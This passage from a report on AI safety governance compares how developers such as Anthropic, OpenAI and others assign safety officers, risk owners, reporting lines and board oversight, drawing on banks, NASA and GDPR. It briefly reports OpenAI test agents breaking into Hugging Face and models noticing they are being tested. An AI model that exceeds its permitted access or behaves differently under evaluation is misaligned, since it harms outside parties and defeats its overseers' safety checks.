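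Amazon's evaluators report a worrying result to three people: the senior vice president whose team built the model, the chief security officer and a lawyer. Senior leadership then makes the decision. The security officer and the lawyer provide some balance, but the vice president has the conflict of interest that a separate safety officer is supposed to avoid. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, gives oversight to a board of four managers: its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them appears to be responsible for launching a product.

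Most of these documents predate California's law, which gave companies a reason to revise them, so anyone relying on one should check the current version.

| Developer and document | Advises | Approves | Can overrule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Specialists and internal critics | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust when comparison with rivals plays a major role | No rule if the two disagree |
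| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Unclear | An "appropriate" governance body | Unclear |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Evaluation staff | Executive officers or their delegates | Unclear |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research, product and specialist reviewers | Leadership team | Unclear |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Evaluation team | Senior leadership | Unclear |
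| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners | Unclear | Unclear |
| G42, February 2025 | Unclear | Governance board of four managers | Unclear |

These are the companies' own descriptions of how they work. Most of the companies describe how a model gets approved, but it is hard to tell from their documents who could reverse a bad approval (right-hand column).

### Risk owners

A safety officer can't follow every risk closely, so some developers also name risk owners, each of whom is responsible for keeping one risk within agreed limits. In its August 2025 document, xAI said it intended to name an owner for each main area of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

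OpenAI now relies more on individual risk owners than it used to. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy and execution of its preparedness framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). After a reorganisation in July 2026, senior staff in existing teams took over the responsibility, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that no single team now has the whole picture. The new arrangement could still produce a cautious decision, since in early August the company slowed its next model because the model's cyber abilities had reached the critical threshold. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed who made that decision, and outsiders can't tell whether the cyber risk owner had the power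 to require it or only to request it.

Specialist owners know their subject better than a generalist, but they are less likely to notice a danger that spans two subjects, such as a model that can break into a laboratory's computers and interpret the research it finds. Someone has to combine their separate assessments, and the safety officer is a sensible choice.

Someone also needs to be responsible for each safeguard. From May 2025 to April 2026, some traffic from outside vendors who collect human ratings of Anthropic's models did not pass through the filters meant to catch dangerous biology questions. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges in that period, according to *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, from the Argentine outlet San Juan 8. Anthropic later reviewed the exchanges and flagged 1,197 conversations as possibly concerning. It found no clearly worrying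 use that gave anyone significant help towards a weapon, but it raised its estimate of the risk because a protection it had believed to be active had been off for months.

The filter may well have had an owner, but it seems that nobody's job included checking that it was running on the vendors' traffic as well as the customers'. A safeguard owner's mandate should list every place where the safeguard is supposed to work and how often the owner has to confirm that it does.

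### An officer who judges his own decisions

Anthropic's safety officer approves releases, interprets the safety policy, and receives reports that the company has violated it. An employee who thinks an approval violated the policy might therefore complain to the officer who gave it, and the officer could reply that the policy, correctly interpreted, allowed the release. That reply might be right, but no one uninvolved in the approval would have checked it.

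Giving one person all of these powers has advantages. Staff answer questions from someone whose signature they need, while a compliance monitor with no say in the release may get the papers a week late. It is also faster, because the person who knows what a threshold was meant to catch can apply it without explaining the tests to a second office. Few people understand both the models and the policy, and a small developer may employ only one of them.

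The recent argument over Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up AI research shows the difficulty. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the wording to make clear that a steady or slowing overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then examined the company's assessment of its models as of 15 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

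On 9 November Anthropic published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the overall direction of the company's research.

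Nothing in this sequence suggests that anyone bent the rule, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But the officer and the chief executive propose the wording of the threshold, the officer interprets it, and the two of them approve the report that applies it. Crossing it also has consequences. A heavily redacted report must then go to an external reviewer, so in reading the threshold the officer is partly deciding whether outsiders get to check his work. (METR's review went ahead without that obligation, at Anthropic's invitation.)

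Kaplan's other post adds to the problem, because a chief science officer would normally be responsible for some research. The EU Code of Practice doesn't allow the executive who monitors risk to have that responsibility. Anthropic can comply by giving the Code's monitoring role to somebody else, but then it has two senior people watching the same risks and needs to explain how their duties relate.

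Anthropic has partly separated the roles. Under its 2025 policy, it sent anonymous reports of noncompliance to the officer. Staff can now send them instead to another executive who doesn't report to him, and a board member receives any report about the officer's conduct. An outside firm also reviews roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The review excludes "substantive outcomes", so the firm could confirm that the officer signed, but probably couldn't object that he interpreted a threshold too leniently.

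On balance, it makes sense for the officer to both approve releases and interpret the policy, because the two duties take the same knowledge. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit or, in a small company, a director from outside management, should investigate complaints about those approvals. The officer should also write down each significant interpretation before the release it affects and send it to the board. This takes perhaps an hour and makes it much harder to adopt a convenient interpretation afterwards.

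### Money, staff and absence

Anthropic's officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy doesn't give him a budget or define "sufficient". An officer who can delay a release but can't pay for the test that would end the delay will look obstructive, and he will probably start to give way. His mandate should therefore include his own testers, money for outside specialists and a reserved share of computing time, and should require the board's agreement to cut any of these during a dispute.

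Anthropic's policy doesn't provide for a deputy either, though the company may have an internal arrangement. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that the company confirmed in 2025 that it had set up an executive risk council, but the policy gives that council no part in approvals. If the officer falls ill in launch week, the company must either wait or accept one signature where it promised two. Microsoft's wording solves this by allowing delegates, but without limits on delegation, an important decision can end up with someone quite junior. The safest course is to name the deputy in advance, give them the same access to test results, and choose someone from outside research and product. The mandate should also state that an unanswered message never counts as approval.

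### Assigning the decisions on a borderline biology result

Borderline results are becoming normal. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that the evidence for today's models "is no longer certain" (quoted in WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). The company responded with stronger restrictions on biological research. According to its governance framework, OpenAI has similarly treated models as having crossed a threshold, as a precaution, when it could not rule that out. Making this a fixed rule would help the officer in the Thursday case, since he would no longer have to prove that the model is dangerous.

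A complete mandate for Thursday might assign the decisions like this:

| Decision | Advises | Decides | Can overrule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the test reliable enough to use? | The tester, whose note stays attached | Biology risk owner | Safety officer, who can order more runs |
| Does the result cross the limit? | Advisory group and an outside biologist | Safety officer | Board committee, in writing |
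| Which safeguards does the model need? | Product head | Biology risk owner | Safety officer, who can require stronger ones |
| Do the safeguards work? | Testers who did not build them | Safety officer | Board committee, in writing |
| May staff use the model in the meantime? | Research head | Safety officer | Chief executive, but only to restrict use further |
| May a business partner have early access? | Product head and lawyers | Chief executive and safety officer, both signing | Board committee |
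| Does the release go ahead? | Advisory group | Chief executive and safety officer, both signing | Board committee; the release waits if the two disagree |
| Should the company restrict the model after release? | Biology risk owner | Chief executive or safety officer, either alone | The two together can restore access |

Under this scheme, one person can stop a model, but two must agree before it goes ahead. This will sometimes delay a harmless model, which will hurt a company in a close race. The delay should usually be short because people have only one place to take each question. The scheme also gives the safety officer a great deal of power, so someone else needs to handle complaints about his decisions.

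Now suppose the mandate is one sentence: "Senior leadership reviews safety findings and takes additional measures as appropriate." The tester files her doubt on Monday. The biology risk owner thinks his job is to run the filters, so he checks them, and they catch every question in her scripts. The advisory group recommends release with continued monitoring, assuming somebody has already decided whether the score crosses the limit. The safety officer, who is at a conference, reads the recommendation, takes it for a decision and doesn't reply. The product head takes his silence for consent. On Wednesday night the chief executive gets a summary that reads "Biology evaluations complete, no objections."

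The model ships on Thursday. Five people and a committee have handled the test result, more or less sensibly, but nobody has decided whether it crossed the limit. If a persistent user later gets the model to produce what the tester feared, the board will be able to find out who saw her note, but it won't find anyone who accepted the risk.

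## Choosing whom the safety officer reports to

A safety officer will be more willing to use his power to delay a release if the person waiting for it can't cut his pay. A company can give one executive every power over the officer, from appointment to dismissal, or divide those powers among several people. The reporting line also affects what the officer learns. An officer close to the researchers hears about problems early but depends on people whose work he may have to stop, while one further away has less to fear but usually hears less about problems.

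| Reports to | What he learns, and when | Who can punish an unwelcome finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head of research | Nearly everything, from before training begins | The research head, whose model he is holding up |
| Head of product, or the general counsel | Launch plans or legal risks; test results mostly near release | The product head or general counsel |
| Chief executive | Summaries from every department, before major decisions; raw results only if he has his own testers | The chief executive |
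| Board committee | Formal papers, perhaps once a quarter | The committee, though managers can stop talking to him |
| Double line: chief executive for daily work, board for appointment, pay and dismissal | What he would learn under the chief executive, plus directors' questions | The board formally; the chief executive in small ways |

In the case of the borderline biology test, an officer in the research department would probably hear about the tester's suspicion over lunch, weeks before Thursday's release. He could ask for different training data while the change was still easy to make. But the research head built the model and writes the officer's appraisal. The research head could also punish him by giving the next few testers to another team, which would be less visible than a dismissal.

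The product division is the worst place for the safety officer. He learns the launch date first and the test results last, and his boss has the biggest stake in launching on time. A general counsel is less attached to the launch and more used to refusing requests, but her job is to protect the company from liability, which isn't quite the same as protecting the public from the model. She might reasonably prefer to keep a doubt about safety in a confidential legal memo that the board may never read. Lawyers should handle the regulatory filings, but they would struggle to judge whether a biology test of the model was sound.

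The chief executive has to care about both the launch and any accident, and a safety officer who reports to him can argue with the research head as an equal. The officer still needs his own testers, or he will see only what other departments send him. If he and the chief executive must both approve a release, someone outside management needs to protect the officer's job, because his approval is a weaker check when the chief executive can dismiss him.

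Reporting only to a board committee provides that protection, but directors meet a few times a year and can't supervise anyone's daily work. Colleagues may also start to treat the officer as an inspector and tell him as little as they can. He could easily learn about a launch only after it has happened, from the papers for the next quarterly board meeting.

The double reporting line is meant to keep the officer involved in the company's daily work while preventing the chief executive from alone deciding whether the officer keeps the job. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulators, recommends something close to this for banks' chief risk officers. Under its 2015 governance principles, the board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. If a bank removes the officer, it should disclose this publicly and discuss the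 reasons with its supervisor.

The double reporting line still leaves the chief executive with influence over the safety officer. Directors who rarely see the officer at work will probably ask the chief executive how well the officer is doing, and the chief executive can leave him out of meetings without changing his salary. The committee should therefore meet the officer regularly without other managers present, and his mandate should give him access to every test result.

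### OpenAI's safety teams, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff so often that it is probably the best-documented case, though the record is mostly press reports and the company's replies.

In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and pledged 20% of its computing power to the team. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which CBS News used in the headline of *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*.

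That July, OpenAI also moved Aleksander Mądry from his post as head of Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. OpenAI did not announce the change publicly, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that by August only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) were still at the company. In October, Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on readiness for such systems, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded his team as well.

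Candela left the Preparedness post in spring 2025 to work on healthcare as a self-described intern. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had spread the preparedness work across several teams and consolidated governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, whose leadership was to rotate every year. One former employee recalled never being able to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

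The post of head seems to have stayed vacant for about ten months, until OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called him "by far the best candidate". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that, around the same time, the company broke up its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven employees elsewhere.

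The largest change came at OpenAI in July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. The Next Web counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* by aidatumpoint. The writer is a little-known commentator, but the claim fits with Chen having sent the memo.

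In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The company had described the change as "streamlining", according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. A spokesperson then denied that the team was gone, but the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. The spokesperson also said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

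The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Next Web points out that nobody disputes that responsibility has been split among separate risk owners. After about five months as head of Preparedness, Scandinaro has moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI may well still have people it calls the Preparedness team, but it hasn't said whether anyone has replaced him as its head.

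### Earlier influence or more independence

Chen explained the July move by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". He also wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them on shorter cycles. On a short cycle, a safety team that first sees a model near the end has little time to change anything. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* also argues for moving safety staff closer to the engineers, because by the end of development the company has already made many of the decisions that shaped the model.

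Critics reply that a safety team inside the research division has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Shorter release cycles make this worse because the research head has more deadlines to meet.

Events in August gave some support to the company's position. After its test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring takes roughly 20% more computing power. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports Glaese as saying that people could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. An executive with authority over both research and safety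 can enforce that more easily than an outside adviser can.

But the break-in may explain this better than the reporting line does. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist while he co-led the Superalignment team, so the team's sponsor in research was about as senior as possible. Yet it never got the computing power it was promised, according to a Fortune report that Obsolete cites. The two figures measure different things (a share of the whole company's computing power and an extra cost on certain runs), but they suggest that placing a safety team inside research doesn't guarantee it resources.

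OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. This is the kind of early influence that Chen promised. The document also says that the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee "may" review and oversee the resulting decisions, whereas the April 2025 framework gave both bodies an oversight role outright. The new wording could just be loose, but if OpenAI means it literally, the research side could make some of these decisions alone.

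Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that Heidecke, Agarwal and several other people with safety or ethics jobs left around the time of the July change. These exits are weak evidence about reporting lines, because people leave for many reasons and most of those who left have not publicly blamed the new structure. According to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, Robinson worked on safety transparency and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. After resigning, he argued in the Atlantic on 3 October that the problem was the company's culture of sprinting from launch to launch, rather than a missing rule. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises the essay. If he is right, a better reporting line would help less than its supporters hope.

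The firing of three safety researchers around the start of October bears more directly on who can punish whom. OpenAI said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that their safety concerns played no part in the firings. Balesni believed the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts.

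Outsiders can't tell which is right. The company's public explanation, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, came from its "research leaders" and describes an internal investigation but doesn't mention a board review. The researchers wrote to the board and the safety committees, but by then they had lost their jobs.

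A board could require someone outside the research line to review any proposal to dismiss a member of the safety staff, though it shouldn't have to approve every dismissal in a large company. The review would protect the staff, and it would protect the company if the dismissal was justified. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed asked the company, in a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That seems the minimum a company should do if it wants employees to talk to its auditors.

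Judging from these reports, the leaders for each risk at OpenAI now report to Jain, Jain to Glaese, Glaese to Chen, and Chen presumably to Altman. The spokesperson in August called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". Both managers between her and the chief executive are responsible for research. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which keeps research executives out of its risk-monitoring role, so someone other than Glaese would probably have to hold that role.

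### Evidence from banks and NASA

Banks are the best source of data on reporting lines, because they had organised their risk staff in different ways and the 2008 financial crisis tested many of them at once.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored just over 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was among its five best-paid executives, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, smaller losses on their worst days in the stock market, and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

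That score mostly measures the officer's standing. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, examines the reporting line itself, comparing American banks' share returns and return on equity during the crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most of them still lost money, but less than the others. Standard measures of good governance, such as the independence of the board, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results.

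Both studies show only a correlation. A cautious bank may give its risk officer a high rank and also turn down bad mortgages, in which case the officer's rank didn't cause the smaller losses. The studies also measured harm to the banks, mainly through their share prices and profits. If an AI model helps someone make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, so a developer's directors may have less reason to listen to a safety officer than a bank's directors have to listen to a risk officer. The direction of the result probably carries over to AI developers, but its size may not.

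NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch, and managers had discussed the strike while the shuttle was in orbit. Safety staff attended those discussions but accepted the analysis of the strike without challenging it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle's safety organisations depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding, which hampered their ability to give independent advice. It recommended giving NASA headquarters direct authority over the programme's safety staff and funding those staff independently.

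Another of the board's findings supports a view closer to Chen's. NASA had separated its system safety engineers, who look for hazards in a design as a whole, from mainstream engineering, so they had too little effect on the design. The board wanted the people who check a programme to be further from it, but it also saw the harm in keeping safety engineers away from the shuttle's designers.

An accident investigation has no comparison group, so nobody can know whether independently funded staff would have spoken up about the foam. The point about money still applies to AI developers. If a safety officer reported to the board but the research department decided how many chips his testers got, he would be formally independent but in roughly the same position as NASA's safety staff.

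### A ready-made legal model

European law already protects one type of company officer whose job includes telling the employer things it may not want to hear. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, many organisations must appoint a data protection officer. Article 38 requires the employer to involve this officer properly and in good time in every issue concerning personal data, and to provide the necessary resources and access. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. An employer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

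An AI developer could already copy most of this into a safety officer's contract. It would need to replace "personal data" with the risks in its safety framework and have the officer report to the board as well, since "the highest level of management" can mean just the chief executive. A contract is weaker than a law because the company can renegotiate it, but a dismissed officer could still sue under it.

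The data protection officer is a less suitable model for a safety officer who has a say in releases. A data protection officer advises and monitors but can't stop a product. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the officer has a conflict of interest if their other duties include deciding why and how the company processes personal data. In 2020, Belgium's data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. By the same reasoning, a safety officer who signs off releases couldn't also monitor them independently.

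If nobody can instruct or dismiss a safety officer who holds a veto, he could block a harmless model for a year on a hunch and never have to defend the decision. The board should therefore keep the power to remove him for poor judgement. The GDPR's protection for data protection officers doesn't rule out removal on that ground either. The board could promise to hear his side first and to put its reasons in writing. The chief executive could ask the board to remove him but couldn't dismiss him.

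### Choosing by company size and by role

The bank risk officers and data protection officers in these comparisons check other people's work. A chief risk officer doesn't normally sell the mortgages, and a data protection officer doesn't design the database. AI safety staff often help build the product as well as check it. Heidecke's job at OpenAI, for example, covered both methods for training models to behave well and tests for dangerous capabilities.

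Much of the argument about OpenAI's organization chart is easier to settle if those jobs are separate. Chen's reason applies fully to people who train a model to refuse dangerous questions, because they have to work with the researchers from the start. But the critics are right that whoever judges whether the training worked shouldn't report to the person who funded it. OpenAI could have moved the first group into research and kept the second outside it.

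Separating testers from researchers has drawbacks. Few people can do either job well, and a tester who spends years away from model training will start to miss things. A company can rotate staff between the two groups, as long as nobody tests a safeguard they built. But a tester who expects to work for the research head next year has a reason to stay on good terms with him, so it would be wise to let staff move freely from research to testing but make them wait before moving back.

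| Size of developer | People who build safeguards | Safety officer who checks them and approves releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few dozen staff | In research | Reports to the chief executive; a director from outside management must agree to any dismissal or pay cut |
| A few hundred staff | In research, with a named lead | Double line; his own testers and a reserved share of computing power |
| Thousands of staff | In research, under a senior head | Double line to a board committee; a larger team and a budget that research doesn't control |

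Headcount is only a guide, because the harm a model can do has little to do with how many people the company employs. A company with 60 employees and a model close to a dangerous threshold should use the arrangement for a larger company. Reporting only to the board suits internal auditors better than the safety officer, because auditors can do their work after a decision is made and the safety officer can't.

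In the smallest companies, one person may have to both build the safeguards and judge them. That person should report to the chief executive rather than the head of research, just as they would if they only judged the safeguards. The company should also pay someone outside to try to break the safeguards before each release.

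## Board committees, internal audit and ways to raise an alarm

A reporting line to the board protects a safety officer only if the directors know enough to act on what the officer reports. Directors work part-time, and most of what they know about a model comes from the managers they are supposed to check. Those managers write the board papers, set the agenda and decide which doubts go into the summary. The directors need their own sources, including auditors who work for them and employees who can reach them directly.

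### What OpenAI's directors found out too late

OpenAI and Microsoft once ran a joint safety board that had to approve new uses of OpenAI's strongest models. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, reported in 2025 that Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious product enhancements. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that only one had been approved. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India before its release without the joint board's approval. Nobody mentioned the test to the directors during a six-hour meeting, and they learned of it only because an employee stopped one of them in the hallway afterward. Toner has also said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

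In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he returned five days later, after a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI staff, who held valuable equity.

The directors had relied partly on a 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who also sat on the board. In October 2025, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sutskever said most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, another executive. So when the directors tried to look beyond what the chief executive chose to tell them, they depended on what Murati, one of his deputies, had collected.

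It is unclear how much of this dispute was about safety. A law firm reviewed the firing for the new board, and OpenAI's summary of the review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. Whatever the motive, the missed approvals show that a board with full legal control of a company can be the last to hear about a release.

The outcome also shows the problem with giving a board only one drastic power. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of the old board who points out that Altman is still there and the directors who cared about safety are gone. A board whose only power over its chief executive is to fire him will rarely use it. Directors are more likely to take a much smaller step, such as delaying a single release.

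### What a committee needs

In the Thursday case, the committee needs the score, the limit, the tester's note and the safety officer's reasons before the launch. It can't do anything useful with a message that only says "Biology evaluations complete, no objections". It should also get a running list of every release, with any exceptions to the normal procedure, so that it can spot a missing approval without anyone having to report it.

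Anthropic's policy has one good defence against filtering, which is that the company shares its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so many people who know the tests could notice if a manager softened a report. The policy is weaker on timing, because the board normally gets the report only after management has approved it. When outside reviewers take part, they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so the directors may finish before the reviewers do. Anthropic says it will try to reverse that order.

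At least one committee member has to be able to interpret the technical evidence. A director with no technical background can ask whether a model's test score was below the limit, but probably won't ask whether the model noticed it was being tested. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes Anthropic's prospectus as saying that such awareness creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A committee that lacks this expertise can hire advisers, as long as it has its own budget and doesn't rely on the research head's staff.

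The committee's private meetings with the safety officer work best on a fixed schedule. If the officer has to request one, colleagues will take the request as an accusation, so the officer will put off asking. The committee should also talk to a few testers each year, because the officer can filter information too.

The committee's power over releases needs to be in writing. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards specify who can pause a release and on what evidence, what has to change before it resumes, and who can override the pause. Whoever overrides it should record the reasons before the release. He also wants the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, to find out whether a pause would cause a financial crisis.

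Anthropic could probably afford a 90-day delay. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Losing a whole quarter's revenue would be far worse than delaying one model, and it would use up about an eighth of that money. A long pause would be harder, because the company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing and can't cancel most of its cloud contracts. Many smaller developers couldn't afford even 90 days, and their directors should know that before they promise anyone a veto.

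### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI rebuilt its oversight after 2023, and its new Safety and Security Committee is strong on paper. Few directors could question a test result as well as two of its members, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in September 2024. Christiano joined in September 2026. He helped develop the main method for training models on human preferences while at OpenAI, and later worked on AI safety for the US government.

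The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints every director of the for-profit company. Its powers come partly from agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the limits of the company's own framework. The power to act in such cases is unusual, and it is valuable because it lets the committee respond to a danger that nobody thought of when writing the framework.

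Under the same agreements, the committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board. There was little separation between the boards at first, because all the other Foundation directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. When they deal with safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. But a director who votes to halt a model may have to discuss the lost revenue at the next meeting.

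Outsiders also can't tell whether the committee has ever used its power. Kolter declined to say in a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings. Confidentiality is reasonable for the details of a dangerous capability, but the committee could publish the number of releases it delays each year without revealing those details. The word "may" in OpenAI's 2026 description of the committee's reviews is also worrying, because the committee can only veto a release if it hears about it in time. A fixed rule that no frontier model ships until the committee has had the test results for, say, five working days would remove that doubt.

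### Anthropic's committee and its trust

Anthropic divides safety oversight between a board committee and a separate trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists two members of the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan's years around clinical trials are useful experience for judging whether a test proves what its authors think it does, but neither man is an AI researcher.

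The prospectus describes the committee as helping to oversee model safety and security. Sharma's account of the release process mentions no separate veto for it. On ordinary releases, the committee can ask questions, and its members can take a dispute to the full board.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to stop investors from pushing the company away from its mission. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls it the company's main innovation on the ordinary public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They include Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the Trust, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October, the physicist Christopher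 Stubbs (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*).

The Trust can elect and remove most of the directors, but it can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and replacing directors is far too slow to affect a launch that is days away. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Trust quicker powers. It can demand an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, and the company needs its approval for the reviewers it chooses. The Trust also gets regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, so it should hear about a worrying model before the next report.

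The Trust does not fully control its majority on the board. It elects three of the seven directors outright, and other shareholders elect three, with the founders holding most of those shareholders' votes. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use their joint share. The two people who approve releases, chief executive Dario Amodei and safety officer Jared Kaplan, are both founders, so they help choose three of the directors who oversee them.

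At least Narasimhan and Liddell owe their seats to the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) also found that, before the company's November listing, the chief executive could break tied board votes. No developer should keep such a rule for safety decisions, since a tie is most likely when the chief executive and the safety officer disagree.

Outsiders would also find it hard to enforce the arrangement. An ordinary investor who thought the company was ignoring the Trust would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing under the trust agreement. In thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them, and the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The description of the Trust seems right, because the trustees' careers make them well placed to notice a chief executive evading oversight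 but less able to tell when a biology test was too easy.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical knowledge | High | Some, from drug trials | Some, from physics |
| Power over a release | Can require safeguards or halt it | No veto in the published process | Approval only when comparison with rivals' models plays a major role |
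| Other powers | Oversees safety practices across the company | Can take concerns to the full board | Elects most directors; can demand outside review |
| When it hears | Unclear | Usually after management approves the Risk Report | The same, plus regular briefings |

OpenAI's committee has more power to stop a model, while Anthropic's rules require management to document and disclose more. A new developer could combine OpenAI's veto with Anthropic's documentation and disclosure rules.

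### Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

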